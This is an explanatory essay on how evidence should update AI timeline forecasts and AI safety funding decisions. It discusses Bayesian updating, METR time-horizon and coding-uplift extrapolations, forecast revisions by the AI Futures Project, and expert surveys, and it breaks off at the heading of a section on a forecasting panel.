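# How Evidence Should Change AI Timeline Estimates and the Funding of AI Safety

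## What a timeline estimate is and how evidence changes it

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of capability or impact. Companies, governments and charitable funders use these estimates to plan. For funders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, the estimate affects how fast to spend, which projects can finish in time, and how much to leave for causes such as global health and animal welfare. Forecasters base their estimates on measurements of what AI systems can do, surveys of experts, the history of earlier technologies and theoretical argument, but they disagree about how much weight to give each. Published estimates range from 2027 to the twenty-second century, partly because of that disagreement and partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

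### One distribution, several summary numbers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, publishes the full probability curves behind his forecasts. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (Forethought, March 2026), reproduces Kokotajlo's curve for when AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The mode, the single most probable year, was 2028, but Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on arrival by then. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

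These numbers all describe one belief. They differ because arrival cannot happen before today but can happen arbitrarily late, so the curve has a steep left side and a long right tail, which puts the median later than the peak. Ord also added up the curve by US presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The most probable year falls in the current term, but the most probable term is the next one, so "the most likely time" depends on the length of the periods being compared.

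Comparing the mode of an old forecast with the median of a new one can misstate how much a forecaster's view has changed. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a detailed scenario of superhuman AI set around their modal year for AGI, 2027; their medians were somewhat later. When the group released a new forecasting model, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output or Kokotajlo's new median. In reply, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed the medians. Kokotajlo's had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years, but subtracting the old mode from the new median makes it look like three and a half. The model's output was a different kind of number again, the date produced when every input takes its median value, which can differ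 significantly from the median of many simulated runs.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of the delay, moving the medians about a year and a half earlier because coding agents had improved faster than the project had expected.

### Different events, different dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, but people disagree about the threshold. According to a February 2026 article in *Nature* that Ord mentions, the best existing systems already qualify. The AI Futures Project reserves the term for systems that meet the top-expert standard in Kokotajlo's curve.

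Transformative AI is AI whose effects change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Ord also requires it to be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its makers did not intend. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in August 2026, reports the same date.

Automated Coder is a narrower milestone, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated when this would happen.

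| Forecaster | Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Kokotajlo, in Ord's essay of March 2026 | AI at the level of top experts in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 |
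| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | about 2029 | 2038 | about 2126 |

Timeline estimates differ partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they define the milestone differently. Comparing one forecaster's estimates from the same month isolates the effect of definition. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for Automated Coder and December 2030 for AGI, a gap of about a year. Lifland's medians were early 2032 and January 2035, a gap of about three years.

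The wording of a question can matter even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. The 50% date for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two events sound almost the same.

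A forecast may also be conditional. The survey asked what would happen if science continued undisrupted. Lifland and colleagues now date milestones on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Before August they had not been clear about this, and some of them had assumed the opposite of what their documents implied. A funder who wants to know when a milestone will actually arrive has to account for a possible slowdown. For example, suppose the chance of arrival by some date is 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The unconditional chance of arrival by that date is then 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 40%.

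### Bayes' rule

Once the event and its conditions are fixed, probability theory determines how far a piece of evidence should shift the distribution. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, found by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding up the products.

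Take three windows in which transformative AI might arrive, and suppose an AI system achieves some striking result. All the numbers here are invented.

| Arrival window | Prior | Likelihood of the result | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.375 |
| 2031–2040 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.375 |
| Later | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.32, and dividing each by 0.32 gives the last column. The probability of the early window nearly doubles. That of the middle window falls from 0.4 to 0.375, because its likelihood of 0.3 is just under the average of 0.32. Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, so likelihoods of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02 would give the same posteriors. The likelihood ratio between the early and late windows is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the odds of early to late arrival rise from 1:2 to 3:2.

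The calculation is arithmetic, but the numbers in the likelihood column are hard to choose because nobody can look them up. A second forecaster with the same priors might think the result only slightly more probable if AI is close, and write 0.5, 0.4 and 0.35. That forecaster's probability for the early window rises only to 0.25, far below the first forecaster's, even though they agree about what happened. Many arguments about whether a new AI result "changes everything" are arguments about these likelihoods.

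Evidence can also make a forecaster less certain. In the example, the probabilities of the three windows end up closer to equal than they began. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should narrow its forecast on average, but that signs of slower progress could widen it by spreading probability over the many years in the right tail.

### Evidence one already expected

If the striking result does not appear, the likelihoods are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, and the same calculation lowers the probability of the early window from 0.2 to about 0.118. Before the test, the forecaster therefore has a 32% chance of moving to 0.375 and a 68% chance of moving to 0.118. The weighted average, 0.32 × 0.375 + 0.68 × 0.118, is 0.2, the same as the prior. Averaged over the possible observations, the posterior must always equal the prior, a law Eliezer Yudkowsky named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

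Evidence that someone fully expected should therefore leave their estimate unchanged, because its likelihood is 1 for every window. Evidence that was less than certain can raise a window's probability, but never above the prior divided by the probability of the evidence. If someone gave a 95% chance that this year's models would break a certain record, and they do, a probability of 0.2 can rise to at most about 0.21.

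The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in a 2023 essay. He had noticed that some people expected AI to improve but still became much more worried each time it did. In his example, a person gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their overall estimate should therefore be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. But the danger feels less real before the model exists, so the person guesses 20% instead of 50% for the first case and reports 18% overall. When the model comes out and is scary smart, they jump to 50%, though most of that increase should already have been in their earlier estimate.

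The law constrains the average change in an estimate, so the direction of a change can still be predictable. In Carlsmith's example, someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect the newspaper to make them slightly surer, with a 1% chance that it shows they were wrong. The law applies to probabilities, such as the chance of AGI by 2030, but not to median dates. Even so, a long run of revisions in one direction is suspicious. Ord cites a chart of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus in which the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. Those forecasters had probably been slow to count evidence they had reason to expect, though a run of surprises would produce the same pattern.

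How surprising a result is depends on what the forecaster expected. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that AI's ability to program would leap in 2025, so that by August AI systems might complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The leap did not come, though progress on that measure was still perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. This gave anyone who had expected the historical rate a reason to move their dates earlier, while anyone who had put real weight on a leap had a reason to lower the probability of the earliest dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that 18 months of results had exceeded the forecasts of superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments), AI experts and Todd himself.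 People who shared those forecasts had therefore not already taken the results into account.

### The same fact reported twice

When a company announces that its new model has set ten records, it is tempting to apply Bayes' rule ten times. That would be correct only if the records were independent of one another within each arrival window. For two pieces of evidence the proper likelihood is

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁ and H)

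If the second report only repeats the first, the last term is 1 in every window and the probabilities should stay the same. A forecaster who overlooks this and applies the invented likelihoods of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 a second time will raise the probability of the early window from 0.375 to 0.58 by counting the same evidence twice.

AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single underlying dimension accounts well for scores on 39 benchmarks. Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since models released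 years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Benchmarks may agree less about models of the same generation, and a surprising score on an unusual test can still provide information that other scores don't.

Forecasting methods can overlap too. Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of Automated Coder from the length of task AI can complete, from the speed-up it gives software engineers and from AI company revenue, and the three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took the agreement as grounds for somewhat more confidence. Some added confidence is fair, but the three estimates should count as more than one piece of evidence and clearly fewer than three. The forecasters use each method only to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) an Automated Coder needs, then use the same model in all three cases to estimate when developers will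 have it. An error in that model would shift all the dates together. The AI Futures Project also concedes that its forecasters may have subconsciously favoured parameters that confirmed their views, and that Lifland saw results from a simplified version of the speed-up method before choosing its inputs.

Double counting can also push forecast dates later. A forecaster might add time because AI systems make mistakes that people have to catch. Halstead points out that these mistakes have already held down the measured speed-up, so a forecast that extends the speed-up trend already includes their effect. Adding more time makes sense only if the mistakes come to matter more than they have so far.

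### Dates, danger and the value of a dollar

A funder who has correctly updated toward earlier AI arrival has an estimate of p, the probability that AI arrives in each window. A funding decision also requires r, the probability of catastrophe if AI arrives in that window, and m, the good that one more dollar does if AI arrives in that window, also called leverage. The overall risk is the sum of p × r over the windows, and the expected value of the dollar is the sum of p × m.

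In the earlier example, let r be 20% for arrival by 2030, 10% for 2031–2040 and 5% for later, again using invented figures. The striking result raises the overall risk from 10% to 12.5% because it changes the probabilities of the windows, while the risk within each window stays the same.

Carlsmith's forecasts show why p and r should be kept separate. He once estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then (p). Dividing 5% by 65% gives a risk of about 8% if such AI is built (r). News that made its arrival by 2070 certain, but didn't change r, should have raised his overall estimate from 5% to about 8%. Carlsmith did later decide that 5% was too low, but he did so because he reconsidered r. He did not expect to feel 92% safe when facing machines that surpass people in science and strategy.

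How much good a dollar does depends on timing and neglect as well as danger. Even in a very dangerous period, a grant may do little good if the period ends before the grant could produce anything. Ord considers a book that needs five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of coming first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He then treats neglect as a separate multiplier. Fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, which makes direct work today worth more, and this effect is sometimes larger than the loss from running out of time. Neglect can also change when the forecast doesn't. If a large new donor pays for the best safety projects, the next dollar from everyone else does less good.

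## The case for relying on measured AI capability

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on results from working AI systems. Its forecasters pick a measurement that has followed a steady trend, estimate what level would correspond to an Automated Coder, and calculate when the trend will reach that level. They then adjust the date for anything they think the calculation leaves out.

The best reason to rely on measured capability is that new data can show a forecast to be wrong within months. Someone who expects AI's abilities to double every seven months will soon find out if they are doubling every four, whereas a general belief that human-level AI is far off may go decades without a clear test. Measurements also make it easier to choose the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. A forecaster who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 can work out roughly what AI should be able to do in 2026 and compare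 that with what it can do.

Trends also give forecasters a check on their intuitions. A reader in a comment thread at AI Futures Project quotes one of the project's forecasters, who saw that the December 2025 model clashed with their intuition, decided the intuition was probably wrong, and moved to later dates. Judgement still has a role, though. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than Automated Coder. Lifland chose 2030 to allow for unknown faults in the model, and now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

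### How METR measures time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, made the project's original measurement. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed rating an AI by the length of the tasks it can do, measured as the time they usually take people with the relevant expertise. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

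AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, meaning it should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. The model may need much less time itself, and it will fail at some shorter tasks.

METR found that the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth then sped up. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. By November 2026, the doubling time given with METR's chart was four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the horizon grows 8-fold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

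In January 2026, Opus 4.5 still had the longest time horizon METR had measured. A METR researcher forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but a month later thought that forecast was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the record doubled every four months, it would rise from 5 hours to 40 in a year.

The measurement becomes less reliable at such lengths. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times before the revision. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Some abilities were still growing exponentially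 but were getting harder to measure.

The recent pace may not last either. *METR Time Horizons*, written when the horizon seemed to be growing tenfold a year, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) takes up a sizable share of developers' computing power. Developers can multiply their spending on a technique quickly only while it is a small part of their budget.

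### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

To turn the time horizon trend into a date, the forecasters have to decide what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. They use a stricter version of the measure, the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. In April, Kokotajlo thought an 80% horizon of one year would be enough.

In August, Lifland and colleagues added methods based on revenue and coding uplift. The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which currently rises by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship but allow for slower revenue growth of five to seven times a year. They also guess how much a company would be earning when it had just built an Automated Coder. Revenue shows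 that customers find AI worth paying for, but it is an indirect measure of coding ability because it also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers.

Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers complete coding work with AI than without it. The forecasters now give the method based on uplift the most weight because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of its time horizon or its maker's revenue. They also expect uplift to follow a more nearly exponential path than time horizon as AI improves. But uplift is harder to measure, because nobody observes how long the same engineers would have taken without AI.

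### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess over 1, or (uplift − 1). If the excess doubles every d months, the time t for uplift to grow from its present value U to a target T is

t = d × log₂((T − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x. The excess over 1x must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible present uplift. Growing the excess from 0.04 to 19 takes 8.9 doublings, or about 44 months, which moves the date to April 2030.

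| Present uplift | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Target | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 months |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months |

An error in present uplift has a fairly small effect on the wait. Halving the excess adds one doubling time, or five months, and cutting it to a twenty-fifth adds less than two years. The target also matters little, since raising it to 32x, the median in the project's full model, adds less than four months. An error in the doubling time, however, changes the whole wait in proportion.

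The doubling time is also the hardest of the three numbers to support with data. In surveys, staff at the AI company Anthropic reported that uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the later survey came after the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

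Kokotajlo's published median for the Automated Coder, November 2027, is about six months earlier than the result of this calculation. It comes from running a weighted mixture of the three methods through a fuller model, in which the doubling time shortens as AI automates more coding tasks and speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo then moved the result one month earlier because events had followed the *AI 2027* scenario at about 75% of its pace.

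### How the forecasts have moved

The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. Since then each update has moved the dates earlier.

| Update | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | new model |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | faster growth in time horizon |
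| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | uplift and revenue methods added |

In the April update, AI Futures Project used METR's revised tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 impressive. The forecasters also gave some weight to sales. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

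On a rough, simplified calculation, about two-thirds of Kokotajlo's shift came from a faster measured trend and one-third from a personal judgement about one model. At the start of 2026, late 2029 was about 47 months away. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 cuts this to about 34 months. Reducing the required horizon to a third removes another 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months. That leaves 28 months and gives a date in spring 2028, close to the median Kokotajlo published.

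In November a different kind of measurement moved the forecasts again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up AI development at the company. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the findings. METR tracked a combined score for Anthropic's models on many tests, most of which had clear goals and checkable answers. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. On that guess, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

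The forecasters had not expected so large an effect so soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the effect was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather use only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

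This is a large change to base mainly on one assessment that outsiders cannot fully check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The result also depends on how METR estimates test difficulty. Under other assumptions, the score rose 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as before. At 1.1 times, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by only 8%.

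The 80% share is disputed too. METR found that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. The researcher Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but he argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that growth in the computing power available for experiments is a likely cause. If so, AI is contributing less to its own development than METR guessed, and there is less reason to expect the acceleration to reinforce itself.

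Tadepalli also objects to using the assessment to predict AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, for which the forecasters now give a 35–65% chance by the end of 2027. People who expect a long wait often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but they doubt that automated researchers could quickly master other fields, because the AI would still need data from outside AI research. The assessment covers only AI development at Anthropic, so it should change these people's forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher much more than their forecasts for AI that matches experts in nearly every field.

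### Which time horizon means full automation?

Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In the December model, Kokotajlo set the requirement at three years and Lifland set it at 125 years. The difference is 5.4 doublings, which would take about two and a half years at the 5.5-month doubling time Kokotajlo was then using. Two people can therefore agree on every METR result and still reach very different dates.

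It is also possible that no finite horizon would be enough. The December model allowed growth to be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. Kokotajlo defended this with a simple picture of how people and AI make progress on a task. Suppose that what a person achieves in time t is h₀ + ht, and what an AI achieves is a₀ + at. The AI has a better start (a₀ is larger than h₀), but the person makes faster progress afterwards (h is larger than a). The person catches up at

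t = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

This time is the AI's horizon in the picture. As the AI's rate of progress approaches the person's, the denominator approaches zero, so the horizon grows without limit even if the AI improves at a steady rate.

A physicist in the AI Futures Project discussion replied that extra time helps people less and less, and eventually stops helping. The physicist also saw no need for an infinite horizon. A software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does about ten years of it, so an AI that was 80% reliable on ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Kokotajlo agreed that the curves bend but said the conclusion still holds when the model includes this. He also accepted that it was reasonable to assume a steady exponential and a lower required horizon, and the model lets users enter those assumptions.

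METR's test conditions create a smaller uncertainty. Another reader pointed out that METR's original study gave models only basic tools, and that the same models might handle longer tasks with better software for dividing up and checking work. The project replied that METR had since compared its set-up with tools such as Claude Code and was somewhat more confident in it, but that lowering the required horizon a little would be reasonable.

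Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, where one more degree always means the same increase in temperature. A straight line on a chart of benchmark scores or time horizons may therefore correspond to a curve in capability itself, and a forecaster cannot tell whether it does. Uplift partly avoids this problem because the milestone can be stated in the same units as the measurement. An uplift of 20x has a practical meaning, whereas it is hard even to imagine testing a 125-year software task. But the same objection applies to the assumption that (uplift − 1) will keep doubling at a constant rate.

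### Reported and measured uplift

Staff surveys are weak evidence of uplift because employees of an AI company may overestimate how much its products help them, and Kokotajlo thinks Anthropic's staff probably do. But he argues that a constant bias would not greatly affect the growth rate. If staff always reported three times the true excess, the real figures would be about 0.08 and 1 instead of 0.25 and 3, and growth would still be twelvefold. The estimate of the doubling time would be wrong if the exaggeration grew between the surveys, which could happen if staff became more enthusiastic about AI as they used it more.

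METR's trials found much less uplift than the surveys. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that in early 2025 AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19%. A later METR study, which Kokotajlo used for his lower bound, found uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR believed these later numbers were too low because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. Greenblatt, who does not rely on the surveys alone, privately estimated an uplift of 1.7x for all AI research and development labour. The uplift for coding alone would presumably be higher.

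Even the lowest of the later figures gives an Automated Coder by 2030 if the excess doubles every five months. But that doubling time comes mainly from the surveys, so someone who trusts the trials more has little reason to accept it. Starting from 1.04x with a ten-month doubling time, an Automated Coder would take about 89 months, which moves the date to early 2034. The disagreement over uplift matters mostly because it also casts doubt on the growth rate.

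METR has been trying other methods. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. In November, METR piloted an experiment that avoids asking people how much AI helps. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

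This figure compares two AI models, so it cannot replace the 2x in the uplift calculation, which compares working with AI to working without it. It is still relevant to how fast uplift is growing. If Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5 times as fast at this task, Fable 5 would have made them 2.7 times as fast, and the excess over 1 would have more than tripled, from 0.5 to 1.7. But this was a single task, and AI tends to do best on tasks like this one, whose results are easy to measure.

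### From benchmarks to real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic, although it cites the AI Futures Project's view that METR's benchmark is the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, where success may take months to recognise. METR tested models on some work of this kind for its November update. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

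OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses data from the company's own research to estimate how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) breaks down the results by how long the tasks would take a person.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
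| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, OpenAI's agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is consistent with the rapid growth METR measured. But their success rates were much lower than those on METR's benchmark for tasks of similar length. The agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, while Opus 4.5 had already reached a 50% success rate on METR's tasks of nearly five hours by January.

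Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The company made these estimates itself, and its staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it was.

Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why good benchmark scores may not carry over to such work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark.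 Real work also requires a model to gather context and use several tools.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

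The 17-point gap between two models with similar index scores is a problem for the revenue method and for METR's assessment of Anthropic, which both use combined benchmark scores to represent capability. The failure to meet the employee standard matters less for a forecast of an Automated Coder, because much of Epoch's work is not coding and nobody at the AI Futures Project claims that AI can already replace employees.

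The gap between benchmarks and real work should delay a forecast more if the gap is growing. If the horizon on real tasks is always a quarter of the horizon on METR's tasks, real work lags by two doublings, which is eight months at the present rate. If judgement improves much more slowly than technical skill, the lag will keep growing. The uplift trend already reflects the mistakes AI makes today, but Halstead worries that judgement could later limit uplift. Once AI can write almost any code, further technical progress would save engineers little time, and uplift could level off well short of 20x.

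## The case for relying on expert surveys, forecasting panels and markets

Forecasts based on measured capability still depend on a few people's choices, such as what time horizon an AI must reach to count as an Automated Coder. Surveys, forecasting panels and markets combine the judgements of hundreds or thousands of people, so no single model has to be right. If some people guess too early and others too late, their errors partly cancel out.

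How much they cancel depends on how independent the errors are. Suppose each person's forecast has a typical error of s years and the errors of any two people have correlation c. The variance of the average of n forecasts is then

s² × (c + (1 − c) / n)

If individual forecasts have a typical error of 10 years and their errors are uncorrelated, the average of 100 forecasts has a typical error of one year. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, the average has a typical error of 7.1 years, and asking 1,000 people instead of 100 barely reduces it. AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same announcements, so their errors are probably correlated. A large survey can therefore measure researchers' opinion precisely and still be far off about when AI will arrive.

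Grace (2025) argues in *FAQ* that surveys are useful because any AI policy is already a bet on some guess about the future, and the pooled guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. Grace still regards the pooled numbers as rough estimates.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 15% took part. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to limit how much strong views about AI risk would affect who took part. Some bias remained because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI sooner than others and were less likely to reply, which probably made the combined dates slightly too late.

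In all three rounds, respondents expected machines to master every task decades before mastering every occupation. The table gives the dates when their combined forecasts reached a 50% probability.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace could not explain the gap, but the two questions differed in other ways. Only the tasks version included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. In the occupations version, people first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about the job that is hardest to automate may have led them to give later dates.

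A second wording effect appeared within each question. Half the respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and the other half gave the probability of it happening within a set number of years. For all tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

The choice of summary also affects the headline date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and used the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the average. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was better than the average, and recommended showing how much respondents disagreed.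 The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

Wording cannot explain the change between 2022 and 2023, because the questions were almost identical. The addition of four venues does not seem to explain it either, since researchers from those venues held similar views to researchers from the original two. Oddly, though, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their expectations of what it would do next. The occupations date had also moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, even though AI improved a great deal in that time. Forecasters should be wary of reading much into the exact size of either change.

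Grace ran another round in 2024 and still described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The 2023 figures are best treated as a record of what researchers thought three years ago.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

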